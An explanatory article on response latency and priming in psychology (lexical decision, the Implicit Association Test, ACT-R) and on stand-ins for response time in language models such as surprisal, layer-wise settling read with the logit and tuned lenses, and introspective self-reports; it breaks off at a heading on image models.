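# Latency and priming as measures of what is salient to a language model

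## How do response times and priming show what comes readily to a person's mind?

Experimental psychologists use response latency and priming to study how people store and retrieve what they know. Response latency, or response time, is the time between the appearance of a stimulus and a person's response to it. Priming is a change in the response to one stimulus caused by an earlier one. For example, people recognise the word "butter" a little sooner when they have just read "bread". For more than fifty years, psychologists have used the two together to infer what comes readily to a person's mind. Researchers have since applied the same methods to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. How well the methods work on these models depends partly on why, and how well, they work in people.

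Response times and priming are meant to measure accessibility, which is how readily stored information comes to mind when it could be used. Accessibility differs from availability, which is whether the information is in memory at all. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) separated the two in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*. Their lists had 12, 24 or 48 words from named categories. People studied a list once, then tried to recall it with or without the category names. They recalled more words with the names, and the advantage grew with the length of the list. Since the names came only at the test, they could not have improved what people had stored, so many of the words that people failed to recall without them must have been in memory. Koriat (2000) gives the everyday example of an acquaintance's name that will not come to mind now but comes later without effort.

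Writers use the related term "salience" in more than one way. The textbook section *Salience and Accessibility Determine Which Expectations We Use* ties salience to the features of the person being judged, and accessibility to the state of the judge's own stored ideas. In a broader sense, salience is the priority that a stored idea or visible feature has over its competitors in a given context. An idea can therefore be highly accessible in general but less salient than another on a particular occasion.

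An indirect measure infers a person's mental state from performance on a task, without asking about the state. Such measures are useful because people may not want to say what is on their minds, or may not know. *The Implicit Association Test* (Ratliff and Smith, 2024) illustrates the second case with word fragments. People who have casually read a list of animal names tend to complete MON, PAN and SHE as "monkey", "panda" and "sheep", where others might write "Monday", "pancake" and "sheet". They do so even when they cannot recall the list. The animal names have become more accessible in memory, and asking them would not reveal this.

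### A lexical decision trial

The usual task for measuring priming is lexical decision. A person sees a string of letters on a screen and presses one key if it is a word and another if it is not, as quickly and accurately as possible. The person is not asked what the word means or what it brings to mind.

Hutchison, Balota and colleagues (2013), in *The semantic priming project*, ran this task with 512 people at four American universities. Each trial begins with a cross in the middle of the screen for 500 milliseconds (ms). A prime, such as CHAIR, then appears in capitals for 150 ms, followed by a blank screen for 50 ms. Next, the target, "table", appears in lower case and stays until the person presses a key or three seconds pass. The prime may change how the person processes the target, and the computer records how long they take to respond to it. Another person sees the same target after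 an unrelated prime, such as WATCH. Half of the targets are nonwords, made by changing a letter or two in real words, so a person who pressed "word" every time would be wrong half the time.

Hutchison and colleagues found that responses took 658 ms on average when the target was the word people most often give as an associate of the prime, and 687 ms when the prime was unrelated. This 29 ms difference is the priming effect. Psychologists call it facilitation because the related prime speeds up the response. A prime that makes the target harder to process produces interference. The researchers made the unrelated pairs by shuffling the related ones, so the same words occur in both conditions and differences in length or familiarity cannot explain the gap.

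The effect goes back to a smaller experiment in Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*. Twelve high-school students saw two strings of letters at once and pressed "yes" if both were words. They responded 85 ms faster to associated pairs such as BREAD–BUTTER (855 ms) than to unassociated pairs such as BREAD–DOCTOR (940 ms), and eleven of the twelve were more than 30 ms faster on the associated pairs. If they had been faster because they were less careful, they would have made more errors on the associated pairs, but they made slightly fewer (6.3 percent against 8.7).

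This first experiment had no prime and target in the strict sense, because both words were on the screen together. But the students seem to have read from the top down, since when one string was a nonword, they answered "no" 183 ms sooner if it was the upper one. Later experimenters showed the words in succession and also found faster responses to related words. The largest test so far, *Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages* (Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues, 2025), covers 25,163 participants and 19 languages. The average effect was about 31 ms, and every language showed priming.

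The effect is real but small, and rather sensitive to the procedure. Hutchison and colleagues had another 256 people read the targets aloud instead of judging them. Priming was 9 ms, compared with 29 ms in lexical decision with the same kinds of pairs and the same timing. When they lengthened the time from the onset of the prime to the onset of the target from 200 to 1,200 ms, the effect in lexical decision fell to 21 ms. Researchers usually treat priming at short intervals as automatic, reasoning that people have no time to guess the target deliberately, but strategy may also contribute at long intervals.

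### Two explanations of priming

The older explanation is spreading activation. On this view, memory is a network in which each word is a node and related words are linked. Reading a word activates its node, and some of the activation spreads along the links to neighbouring nodes. In an example from *Integrating language model embeddings into the ACT-R cognitive modeling framework* (Meghdadi, Duff and Demberg, 2026), reading "snow" partly activates "ski", so a person recognises "ski" faster if it appears soon afterwards.

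ACT-R, a long-established computer model of human cognition, puts this into equations. Somewhat simplified, the activation of a target word *i* while a person still has the prime *j* in mind is

$$A_i = B_i + W_j S_{ji} + \text{noise}$$

Here $B_i$ is the word's resting activation, which is higher for words that the person has met often or recently. $S_{ji}$ is the strength of the association between prime and target, and $W_j$ is the weight that the prime carries. If the two words share an attribute, such as belonging to the domain of winter, then

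$$S_{ji} = S - \log(\text{fan}_j)$$

where $S$ is a maximum strength and $\text{fan}_j$ is the number of items in memory with that attribute, including the prime itself. If "snow" and "ski" are the only winter words that a person knows, the fan is 2 and the strength is $S - 0.69$ (with natural logarithms). A third winter word lowers it to $S - 1.10$. A prime with many associates therefore helps each of them less. Meghdadi and colleagues replaced the hand-written attributes with measures of similarity that they took from language models, and compared several versions of the resulting model with the response times of the Semantic Priming Project. The version that fitted best kept a penalty of this sort.

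In ACT-R, retrieval time falls exponentially as activation rises. The same increase in activation therefore cuts more milliseconds from the retrieval of a slow word than of a fast one, so a larger priming effect does not necessarily mean a stronger association.

Ratcliff and McKoon (1988), in *A Retrieval Theory of Priming in Memory*, proposed a rival account known as compound-cue theory. In this account, the prime has its effect only when the target appears and the two words form a single cue for searching memory. The better the pair matches what is in memory, the more familiar it seems, and the faster the person responds "word". BREAD and BUTTER match well because people have stored them together.

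The two theories disagree about what a priming effect reveals, although an effect of 30 ms would look the same under both. According to spreading activation, the prime changes the target's state in memory before the target appears. According to compound-cue theory, the prime changes only the cue and leaves the target's state as it was.

Nonword primes can help distinguish spreading activation from compound-cue theory. Neither the nonword "lonk" nor the word "sand" is linked to "tiger", so spreading activation predicts equal response times to "tiger" after either prime. Compound-cue theory predicts a slower response after "lonk", because a pair that includes a nonword is less familiar. Ratcliff and McKoon found this slowing in their laboratory, but the psychologist Timothy McNamara did not, using what looked like the same procedure. In *Inhibition From Nonword Primes in Lexical Decision Reexamined*,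 Zeelenberg, Pecher and colleagues (1998) traced the difference to the instructions. Two of them visited both laboratories, took part in the experiments, and noticed that only Ratcliff and McKoon told participants that prime and target might be related.

They then ran the experiment with both sets of instructions, on 24 people each. With the hint, people took 579 ms to respond after a nonword and 547 ms after an unrelated word, a difference of 32 ms. Without it, they took 514 and 512 ms, a difference of 2 ms. Ordinary priming from related words hardly changed (35 ms with the hint, 32 ms without). Neither theory predicts that one sentence in the instructions should produce the nonword effect, and Zeelenberg and colleagues suggested that competition between the two possible responses might explain it. The result is awkward for anyone who wants to infer the contents of memory from response times,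 because the instructions changed the effect while the associations between the words presumably stayed the same.

Later evidence somewhat favours the compound cue. In *The Onset and Time Course of Semantic Priming During Rapid Recognition* (2017), Hoedemaker and Gordon had people respond by moving their eyes to the next word, which is much faster than pressing a key. Priming first became detectable about 260 ms after people saw the target, and it was larger in slow responses than in fast ones. They argued that a head start should help fast and slow responses equally, whereas a prime that people draw on during recognition should help most when recognition is hard. This is a good argument against a fixed head start, but a weaker one against a model like ACT-R, in which the benefit of activation already grows with retrieval time.

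### From words to attitudes

The social psychologist Russell Fazio largely introduced response speed into the study of attitudes. He treated an attitude as an association in memory between an object and an evaluation of it. Two people asked whether they like spiders may both press "no", but one answers at once because the evaluation comes to mind along with the spider, while the other has to work out an opinion first. Their answers give only the direction of their attitudes, so researchers use response speed to measure how accessible those attitudes are.

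This still involves asking for the attitude openly. Evaluative priming, which Fazio and colleagues used in 1995 to study racial attitudes, measures it without asking. The reasoning is that "good" should be easier to classify as a positive word just after "ice cream" than just after "famine". The *Evaluative Priming Task* from Millisecond, which makes software for psychological experiments, uses pictures of flowers and insects as primes. A picture appears for 315 ms, a blank screen follows for 135 ms, and then the person has up to 1,750 ms to classify an adjective as positive or negative. The task also includes pictures of cars and appliances, which make its purpose harder to guess.

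Before the main test, participants classify the same adjectives after a row of plus signs, which should neither help nor hinder, to give a baseline. Suppose someone takes 700 ms to classify a positive adjective at baseline and 660 ms after a picture of a rose. The facilitation score is 40 ms. A negative score means that the picture slowed the response. A person who finds roses pleasant should show facilitation for positive adjectives, without having said anything about roses.

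The best-known indirect measure of attitudes is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. Visitors to one research website, Project Implicit, have completed it more than forty million times. The test uses no prime. People do two sorting tasks with the same pair of keys, and the test measures how much sharing the keys slows their responses.

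In the version on age that Ratliff and Smith describe, faces and words appear one at a time. In one block of trials the person presses "E" for an old face or a positive word and "I" for a young face or a negative word. In another block the faces change sides, so that young faces share a key with positive words and old faces with negative ones. The usual form of the test surrounds these two critical blocks with practice, and runs to seven blocks in all:

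1. faces alone
2. words alone
3. faces and words together, as practice
4. the same combination again, at greater length
5. faces alone, with the keys reversed
6. the new combination, as practice
7. the new combination again, at greater length

Half of the participants normally meet the two combinations in the opposite order.

A pairing that agrees with a learned association is association-compatible, and one that goes against it is association-incompatible. Flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones are the standard compatible case. The score is the difference between the average response times in the two combinations, divided by the standard deviation of the person's response times across both:

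$$D = \frac{\bar{t}_{\text{incompatible}} - \bar{t}_{\text{compatible}}}{SD}$$

If someone averages 900 ms on one combination and 750 ms on the other, with a standard deviation of 300 ms, their score is the 150 ms difference divided by 300 ms, or 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps slow responders from getting large scores just because all their times are long.

Researchers disagree about what the score measures. Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji, who introduced the idea of implicit attitudes in 1995, described them as traces of experience that people cannot identify by introspection, and many readers took this to mean that the test reveals the unconscious. Ratliff and Smith reject that reading because people can predict their own scores to some degree. They hold that the distinguishing feature is automaticity, meaning that the association affects performance whether or not the person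 intends it to. Some researchers go further and treat the score as a measure of accessibility (what comes to mind most easily at that time and in that situation) more than of lasting belief. Researchers disagree just as much about how stable a single person's score is and how well it predicts behaviour.

### Faster does not always mean more accessible

All of these methods rest on the same inference: if a person responds faster, the content that the response needed was more accessible. An assumption that connects a measured quantity to the internal state it should reveal is a linking hypothesis. This one is plausible, but response time contains more than retrieval. Meghdadi and colleagues break a lexical decision into three steps, which in ACT-R follow one another:

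$$RT = t_{\text{see}} + t_{\text{retrieve}} + t_{\text{press}}$$

Only the middle term has to do with accessibility. A change in either of the others moves the total just as well.

Hoedemaker and Gordon compare an earlier experiment of theirs, in which people responded with their eyes, with a large database of ordinary lexical decisions, in which people pressed keys. Target words after unrelated primes took 384 ms on average with the eyes, and the same words took 595 ms with keys. This difference doesn't show that the words were more accessible to the people in the first study, because skilled readers have moved their eyes from word to word many thousands of times, while pressing a key to declare that something is a word is new to them. The priming effect for the same pairs of words was 23 ms with the eyes and 34 ms with keys, which suggests stronger priming with keys. But as a share of the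 unrelated response time, the effects were nearly equal, at 6.0 percent with the eyes and 5.6 percent with keys.

Experimenters compare each person's response times in two conditions, using the same task and keys. Seeing and pressing take about the same time in both conditions, so subtracting one response time from the other removes the time spent on them. This fails when something other than retrieval differs between the conditions. For example, someone who becomes more cautious in the harder block of an Implicit Association Test (IAT) will slow down there, which increases the difference between the blocks even though no association has changed.

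Comparisons between groups are even riskier. Hutchison and colleagues warn that people who are slow in general show inflated priming effects, which researchers have sometimes mistaken for unusually strong priming in the group. Their remedy is to express each response relative to that person's own average and spread before comparing people. This adjusts for overall speed, but it cannot show whether a person was slow because the word came late to mind or because they wanted to be sure.

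### The vocabulary of language models

A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of computational stages called layers. Each layer revises every token's vector based on the tokens before it, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings". One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

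A forward pass produces a next-token probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, which is how likely that token is to come next given the text so far. To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass.

Researchers often convert the probability of a word into its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the word in its context:

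$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{context})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2. If a model gives "butter" a probability of one half after "bread and", the surprisal is 1 bit; if the probability is one in 1,024, the surprisal is 10 bits. Each time the probability halves, the surprisal rises by one bit. When a word consists of several tokens, its surprisal is the sum of the tokens' surprisals.

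Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, only to predict the next token, or unit of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may answer a question with more questions if a page like that would plausibly continue that way. Further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation turns it into an instruct model, the kind most people use. Many recent models are also trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The tokens that such a reasoning model writes before its final answer are called reasoning tokens, and they can number from a handful to many thousands, depending on the problem and the model.

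## What could "salient" and "response time" mean for a language model?

For a language model, "salient" can mean at least four things, and "response time" means little until researchers choose a proxy for it. Their choices limit what an experiment can show.

Suppose a model has to summarise a clinical trial in which a new drug did not reduce attacks among 412 patients with asthma (p = 0.41). If the summary begins "In a trial of 412", the next word is almost certainly "patients". That word has a high output probability only because few other words fit there, and it is not the main point. If the summary is limited to ten words, it will probably mention asthma and the drug and leave out the p-value. Asthma and the drug then have priority in selection, meaning that the model keeps them when it cannot keep everything.

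The word "not" matters in another way, by influencing the output. Attribution methods measure this influence for each part of the input, for instance by deleting a word and recording how the probability of the output changes. Researchers often display the results as coloured text or images called saliency maps. If deleting "not" cuts the probability of the continuation "failed" from 0.60 to 0.05, the influence of "not" is log₂(0.60/0.05), or about 3.6 bits, even if the summary never contains the word. Finally, content can be available for report, meaning that the model can state it when asked. For example, if someone asks the model which details matter most, it may name the p-value it left out.

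Psychologists use "salience" to mean priority over competitors in a given context, and the closest match in a language model is priority in selection. High output probability is more like accessibility. It can even be the opposite of salience in everyday speech, where a word stands out because nobody expected it.

### What models keep when space runs out

Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, studied priority in selection by limiting the length of summaries. They had 13 models summarise the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, assuming that a model drops the least important content first. The models ranged from open ones with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

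The documents were 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from papers on language technology, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers, and 90 meeting transcripts. Trienes and colleagues chose these partly because people rarely summarise such texts, so the models could not rely much on summaries in their training data.

To track what survived, they used questions that most documents of a type answer, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?" GPT-4o proposed the questions, and the researchers merged those that asked for the same thing. Another model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into single claims. A third program then checked which claims the summary supported. The score for a question *t* and a summary *s* is the share of supported claims:

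$$f(t,s) = \frac{1}{|A_t|}\sum_{a \in A_t} e(a,s)$$

Here $A_t$ is the set of claims in the answer, and $e(a,s)$ is 1 if the summary supports claim *a* and 0 otherwise. If an answer has six claims and a 20-word summary supports three of them, the score is 0.5. A question that scores well even in the shortest summaries has high priority.

Topics appeared in a clear order as the summaries got longer. For clinical trials, even ten-word summaries included the focus of the study and the condition being treated, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared in summaries of 100 words or more. The order did not simply follow how common each topic was. Only 26 percent of the abstracts mentioned adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts kept a fairly steady share of that information.

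Each model also included much the same information each time it summarized a document. Trienes and colleagues generated five summaries for each document and length, and compared them claim by claim. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among a model's own summaries was about 0.80 for clinical trials and 0.75 for the other documents. Models from the same developer were not consistently more alike than models from different developers.

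The researchers then asked the models directly. Each model rated the importance of every question from 1 to 5, five times over, with the questions in a different order each time. Eighteen human experts did the same rating. The scores for three of the questions show how far apart the answers can be (Trienes and colleagues rescaled the summary scores to the same 1–5 range):

| Question | Priority in summaries | Model's rating | Experts' rating |
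|---|---|---|---|
| What significant statistical results are reported? (clinical trials) | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| What broader context or field does the study address? (astrophysics) | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| What was the main intervention? (clinical trials) | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

The correlation between a model's ratings and its own summaries averaged 0.33, ranging from 0.12 for OLMo, a small open model, to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. These correlations are low partly because the ratings changed from one run to the next. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with each other at 0.76 and its summary scores at 0.98. That much noise would limit the correlation between ratings and summaries to about √(0.76 × 0.98), or 0.86. The actual correlation was 0.50, so noise cannot fully explain why it was low.

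Another reason the ratings and summaries didn't match is that the models rated questions for a whole type of document, then summarised particular ones. A person who considers statistics essential in general might still leave them out of a ten-word summary. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and the stronger ones gave ratings closer to their behaviour, so newer models may do better.

Averaged over documents, the summary scores correlated at 0.98 between runs, but a baseline that selected content at random reached 0.92, presumably because some questions are easy to answer from almost any excerpt. The random baseline also correlated with the experts' ratings nearly as well as the models' summaries did (0.22 against an average of 0.24). The claim-by-claim agreement is therefore better evidence of stable priorities than the 0.98 correlation, but neither result shows that the models' priorities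 resemble those of experts.

### The case for and against asking

Content can also change what a model writes without the model being able to report it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, inserted concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. To insert a concept such as bread, they took the difference between the model's internal vectors for text about bread and for neutral text. They then added this difference to the vectors at one layer while the model answered whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

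Across 821 concepts, Qwen answered yes in up to 53.9 percent of its coherent responses, depending on the layer, and never in 30 trials without an injection. It named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent. Of the wrong concepts it named, 74.8 percent were "apple", whatever Lederman and Mahowald had injected. Some of the yes answers were not really detection. In one setting where the evidence for detection was relatively good, the injection also led Qwen to answer yes 29 percent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands.

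Lederman and Mahowald also examined the "no" answers with the logit lens, which reads a next-word prediction out of an intermediate layer by applying the model's final output step to it. In the middle layers, "yes" was often 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no" than it was without an injection, but the later layers reversed this. For ordinary questions with an obvious "no" answer, the injection lowered the relative probability of "yes". Some information about the injection was therefore present inside the model even when the model answered "no".

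Still, asking a model takes little compute and needs no access to its internals, so it works on commercial systems. Martorell (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, tested this approach on four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. A small Llama model held 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. At each turn, it was asked to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9.

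The most probable digit was nearly always the same, so Martorell used the average of all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. If a model gives "7" a probability of 0.6 and "8" a probability of 0.4, its rating is 7.4. To measure the state independently, Martorell trained a probe, which finds a direction in the model's internal vectors that separates, for example, happy responses from sad ones. Correlations between the ratings and the probe's readings from before the question ranged from 0.40 to 0.76.

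*Don't Ask*, a revised version by Martorell and Bianchi later in the year, weakened the case for asking. It tested eight models with up to 27 billion parameters. Pushing the internal vectors along a probe's direction moved the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, which confirmed that the ratings depend on something inside the model. But the question itself shifted the state by about 3.1 standard deviations, and the ratings mostly followed the state after this shift and barely followed the state before it.

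The ratings were not specific either. In six of the seven Llama and Gemma models, the rating of a state was, on average, more closely associated with the probe for some other state than with the probe for the state being rated. A model's ratings of itself also resembled its ratings of the user. The larger models tested showed a clearer difference between the ratings of themselves and of the user, but their ratings were no more specific to the state being rated.

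In priming terms, the question primes the state it asks about. That is a strong reason to look for indirect measures, which never name the state, although their prompts could also disturb it. The evidence is limited because Martorell and Bianchi used one wording and one scale, gave the models no chance to reason first, and studied emotion-like states, which differ from the salience of a fact or a word. A probe applied just as the model produces a rating may also pick up the rating itself.

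### Why clock time will not do

A person who has to search for a name takes longer to say it than one who knows it at once. A standard language model does not, because every token passes through the same layers whether it is easy or hard. According to *SD²* (2025), a paper on faster text generation, ordinary generation spends precisely the same computation on each token regardless of apparent difficulty. (Strictly, tokens late in a long text cost a little more, since each layer has more earlier text to draw on, but that depends on the length of the text and not on what it is about.)

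The time a model takes to write a response depends on other things. *Beat the long tail* (2025), on speeding up the generation of text during training, breaks it into three parts:

$$T = C + c_{\text{base}} N_{\text{passes}} + c_{\text{tok}} N_{\text{tokens}}$$

$C$ is overhead outside the model. Each forward pass takes a fixed time, $c_{\text{base}}$, for jobs such as moving the model's parameters around the chip, and each token adds computing time, $c_{\text{tok}}$. The equation has no term for how hard the content was to retrieve. A model will probably take longer to name the capital of Burkina Faso, "Ouagadougou", than the capital of France, "Paris", but only because "Ouagadougou" has more tokens. With a commercial model, the time a user measures also includes network delay and the wait while the provider's computers serve other customers.

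As described earlier, human response time consists of seeing, retrieving and pressing. Subtracting response times between conditions works because only retrieval varies between them. In a standard transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), the step most like retrieval takes a fixed time for each token, so the same subtraction leaves almost nothing to interpret.

One exception is early exit, where a model stops at an intermediate layer if its prediction there is confident enough, so easy tokens take less time.

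Speculative decoding, which many providers use, also makes speed depend on the text. A small, fast model drafts a few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. If the small model drafts $\gamma$ tokens at a time and the large one accepts each with probability $\alpha$, *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the average time per token as

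$$\bar{t} = \frac{(1-\alpha)(t_P + \gamma t_Q)}{1-\alpha^{\gamma}}$$

where $t_P$ and $t_Q$ are the times that one pass takes in the large and the small model. Take four drafted tokens, 40 ms for the large model and 2 ms for the small one. On predictable text, with an acceptance rate of 0.8, a token takes about 16 ms. At a rate of 0.5 it takes about 26 ms. This is a real difference in response time, and it does depend on the content. But it reflects how well the small model anticipates the large one, so a different small model would change the times and leave the large model exactly as it was.

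Looped models are the most interesting exception. They apply the same layer or block of layers repeatedly, rather than a stack of different layers, so they can do more computation without writing out longer reasoning. In the basic design, every token goes through the same number of loops. *LT2* (2026) also describes a variant that stops looping on a token once its vector has settled. The number of loops in that variant would be the nearest thing to a human response time, since the model's own processing determines when it stops.

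But the number of loops can also vary for reasons other than difficulty. The looped models in *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage* (2026) can run at different depths so that their operator can choose between speed and quality. A depth chosen this way reflects the operator's budget, not the content.

### Three stand-ins for response time

Clock time is not a useful measure for most models, so researchers use other quantities instead, called latency proxies here. Each proxy needs its own hypothesis linking it to accessibility.

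Surprisal is the easiest measure to obtain. The linking hypothesis is that content with lower surprisal is more accessible to the model. But several words can express the same content. If a model divides its probability evenly between "sofa" and "couch", each word has a surprisal of at least 1 bit, however accessible the idea of a sofa is.

The depth at which an answer settles is the layer from which the model's preferred answer no longer changes. The linking hypothesis here is that an answer that settles in an early layer needed less processing, and was therefore more accessible, than one that settles late. There is some evidence that depth carries information beyond how surprising a word is. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, found that people spend longer on words that a model resolves late than on equally surprising words that it resolves early.

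For reasoning models, a third possible proxy is the number of reasoning tokens they write before answering. This assumes that longer reasoning means the answer took more work. Unlike the other two proxies, this one takes real time, but a model may also write more because its training rewarded thoroughness, much as a cautious person responds slowly.

Only surprisal has a long record in psychology, and the record concerns a different question from the one that these experiments ask.

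### Surprisal and human reading time

People read a word faster when the context leads them to expect it. An example in *Causality and signalling of garden-path sentences* is "shark", which readers expect more after "The coast guard had warned that someone had seen a" than after "The zoo keeper explained that the lifespan of a". Surprisal theory holds that the difficulty of a word is proportional to its surprisal. In its simplest form, reading time is then

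$$RT(w) = a + b \times \text{surprisal}(w)$$

where $a$ covers everything else that takes time, such as the length of the word, and $b$ is the extra time per bit. If $b$ were 3 ms, a word with a probability of one in four would take 3 ms longer than a word with a probability of one half. A word with a probability of one in 2,048 would likewise take 3 ms longer than one with a probability of one in 1,024.

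The theories differ on that second prediction. If readers save time by preparing for likely words in advance, the time saved should be proportional to a word's probability, so two very unlikely words should take almost the same time to read. If readers spend the time revising their interpretation of the sentence, it should be proportional to the word's surprisal, and should keep increasing as words become less likely.

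*Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* (Shain, Meister and colleagues, 2024) compared the two views in six English datasets with more than 2.2 million data points. On the first view, reading time should hardly change once a word's probability falls below about 2 percent. Instead, it kept rising, roughly in a straight line with surprisal, which favours the second view. This matters for interpreting surprisal as accessibility, because on the second view a slow reading time reflects the effort of updating one's understanding of the sentence more than the state of the word in memory.

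The effect also depends on the reader. In *Executive resources shape the impact of language predictability across the adult lifespan*, reading time rose by about 2.1 percent for each standard deviation of surprisal, a difference of about 118 ms between the least and most surprising words. The increase was smaller when people did a memory task at the same time, even though the words and their surprisal were the same.

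The results for brain responses are similar but less consistent. The N400 is an electrical response that peaks about 400 ms after a word appears and is smaller when the word fits its context. Michaelov and Bergen (2020), in *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?*, ran the sentences from eleven N400 experiments through two older language models. In most cases, surprisal differed between the same conditions as the N400. One exception involved the word "rarely". In people, it reduced how much a typical object lowered the N400, such as "defendants" in a sentence about whom prosecutors accuse. It did not have this effect on the models' surprisal.

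All this research uses a model's surprisal to predict a person's reading time. It does not directly support treating surprisal as the model's own response time. People take longer to read a surprising word, but a standard model does no extra computation for it. The research does give a reason to think that probability in context and processing difficulty are related in at least one system, the human reader.

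### Why better models can predict reading time worse

For years, better language models predicted reading times better, but the trend then reversed, which suggests that surprisal is not a straightforward measure of how readily words come to mind. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 17 models from three families on two sets of reading times. In every family, the smallest model fitted best, and the fit worsened with each increase in size. The larger models assigned too high a probability to nouns, adjectives and names, so the reading times they predicted for these words were too short. Shain and colleagues likewise found that the small version of GPT-2 predicted reading times better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters.

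The amount of training matters as well as model size. A few months later, Oh and Schuler reported in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023) that most models fit reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, which is very little by current standards, and then diverge from human expectations.

One possible reason larger models fit human reading times less well is that they predict rare words better than people do. In *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, Oh and colleagues (2024) found that the fit worsened with size most for the least frequent words. Large models learn to predict these words from subtle clues, some of them far back in the text, while human readers still slow down. Restricting how much earlier text a model can use removes some of this advantage and may make the model fit people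 better.

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, go further and propose that reading time mainly follows very simple statistics about how common a word is and how often it follows the one or two words before it. They argue that readers have little time to work out a full interpretation of the text before planning their next eye movement. People usually look at a word for less than 250 ms, and the brain has to begin planning the movement to the next word well before it happens. They estimate that this planning starts no later than 450 ms after the eyes reached the previous word, when the brain is still activating the previous word's meaning.

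They tested this on two eye-tracking datasets and three families of models, using copies of each model saved during training. The copies whose surprisal best matched the simple word statistics also best matched reading times. For the Pythia models, these two matches were almost perfectly correlated (0.993 for word-pair statistics and time spent on a word at first reading). This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both matches change during training and could share some other cause. The timing argument and the separate finding that statistics on single words and pairs beat those on longer sequences make the proposal more convincing.

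*Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) found that a memory limit modelled on people's made the fit to reading times worse. This result doesn't fit the idea that readers simply use less context. The way a model loses context may matter as much as the amount it loses.

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, suggest that researchers have been taking surprisal from the wrong layers. They used the logit lens to compute surprisal at every layer of 21 models, and found that intermediate layers of large models matched human data as well as small models did, or better. On one set of stories that people read at their own pace, surprisal from the first fifth of the layers improved the fit by 23.6 on average, compared with 7.1 for the last fifth. When people read the same stories by choosing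 the right next word from two options, which is slower, the last fifth did better (31.8, compared with 1.6 for the first fifth). On this account, large models still contain human-like expectations, but later layers revise them.

But early layers may play different parts in different models. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, traced the probabilities of words that people had suggested to complete 3,085 sentences, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". The final probabilities from GPT-2 and a Pythia model of similar size correlated at 0.92, but the probability of a likely word grew gradually from layer to layer in Pythia and jumped between the last two layers in GPT-2. Two models can give a word nearly the same surprisal after quite different computations, so surprisal alone cannot show how early the word became available in either model.

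## Does the layer at which an answer settles behave like a reaction time?

In some ways it does. When a tempting wrong answer competes with the right one, the right one usually settles in a later layer, much as people take longer over such questions. But the method researchers use to read the model's intermediate states can also move that layer by a quarter of the model's depth or more.

### Reading a prediction out of a middle layer

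The simplest way to follow a prediction as it develops is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020.

Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector that it receives:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies these final steps to the vector from an earlier layer:

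$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(\text{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U)$$

In a 32-layer model, the reading at layer 10 is the prediction the model would make if layers 11 to 32 added nothing.

The later layers do add something, which makes the logit lens less reliable. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in more than half the layers of two models, the logit lens often returned the token the model had last read. In a third model, GPT-Neo, it systematically favoured some words over others. Averaged over a large amount of text, its word probabilities differed from the model's real output by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

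Their remedy, the tuned lens, first translates the vector into the form that the final step expects:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The tuned lens has a separate matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$ for each layer. These were trained to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final output, while the model was left unchanged. Because the target was the model's output and not the correct next word, training did not push the lens to learn facts that were missing from the model. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens, and its predictions were better at every depth.

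A lens trained to predict the model's final answer may also respond to early clues before the model has turned them into an answer. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by removing the directions in the vectors that mattered most to the lens, and found that these tended to matter to the model's output too. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the model had already combined the clues at the layer the lens was reading.

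### Prediction depth in image models

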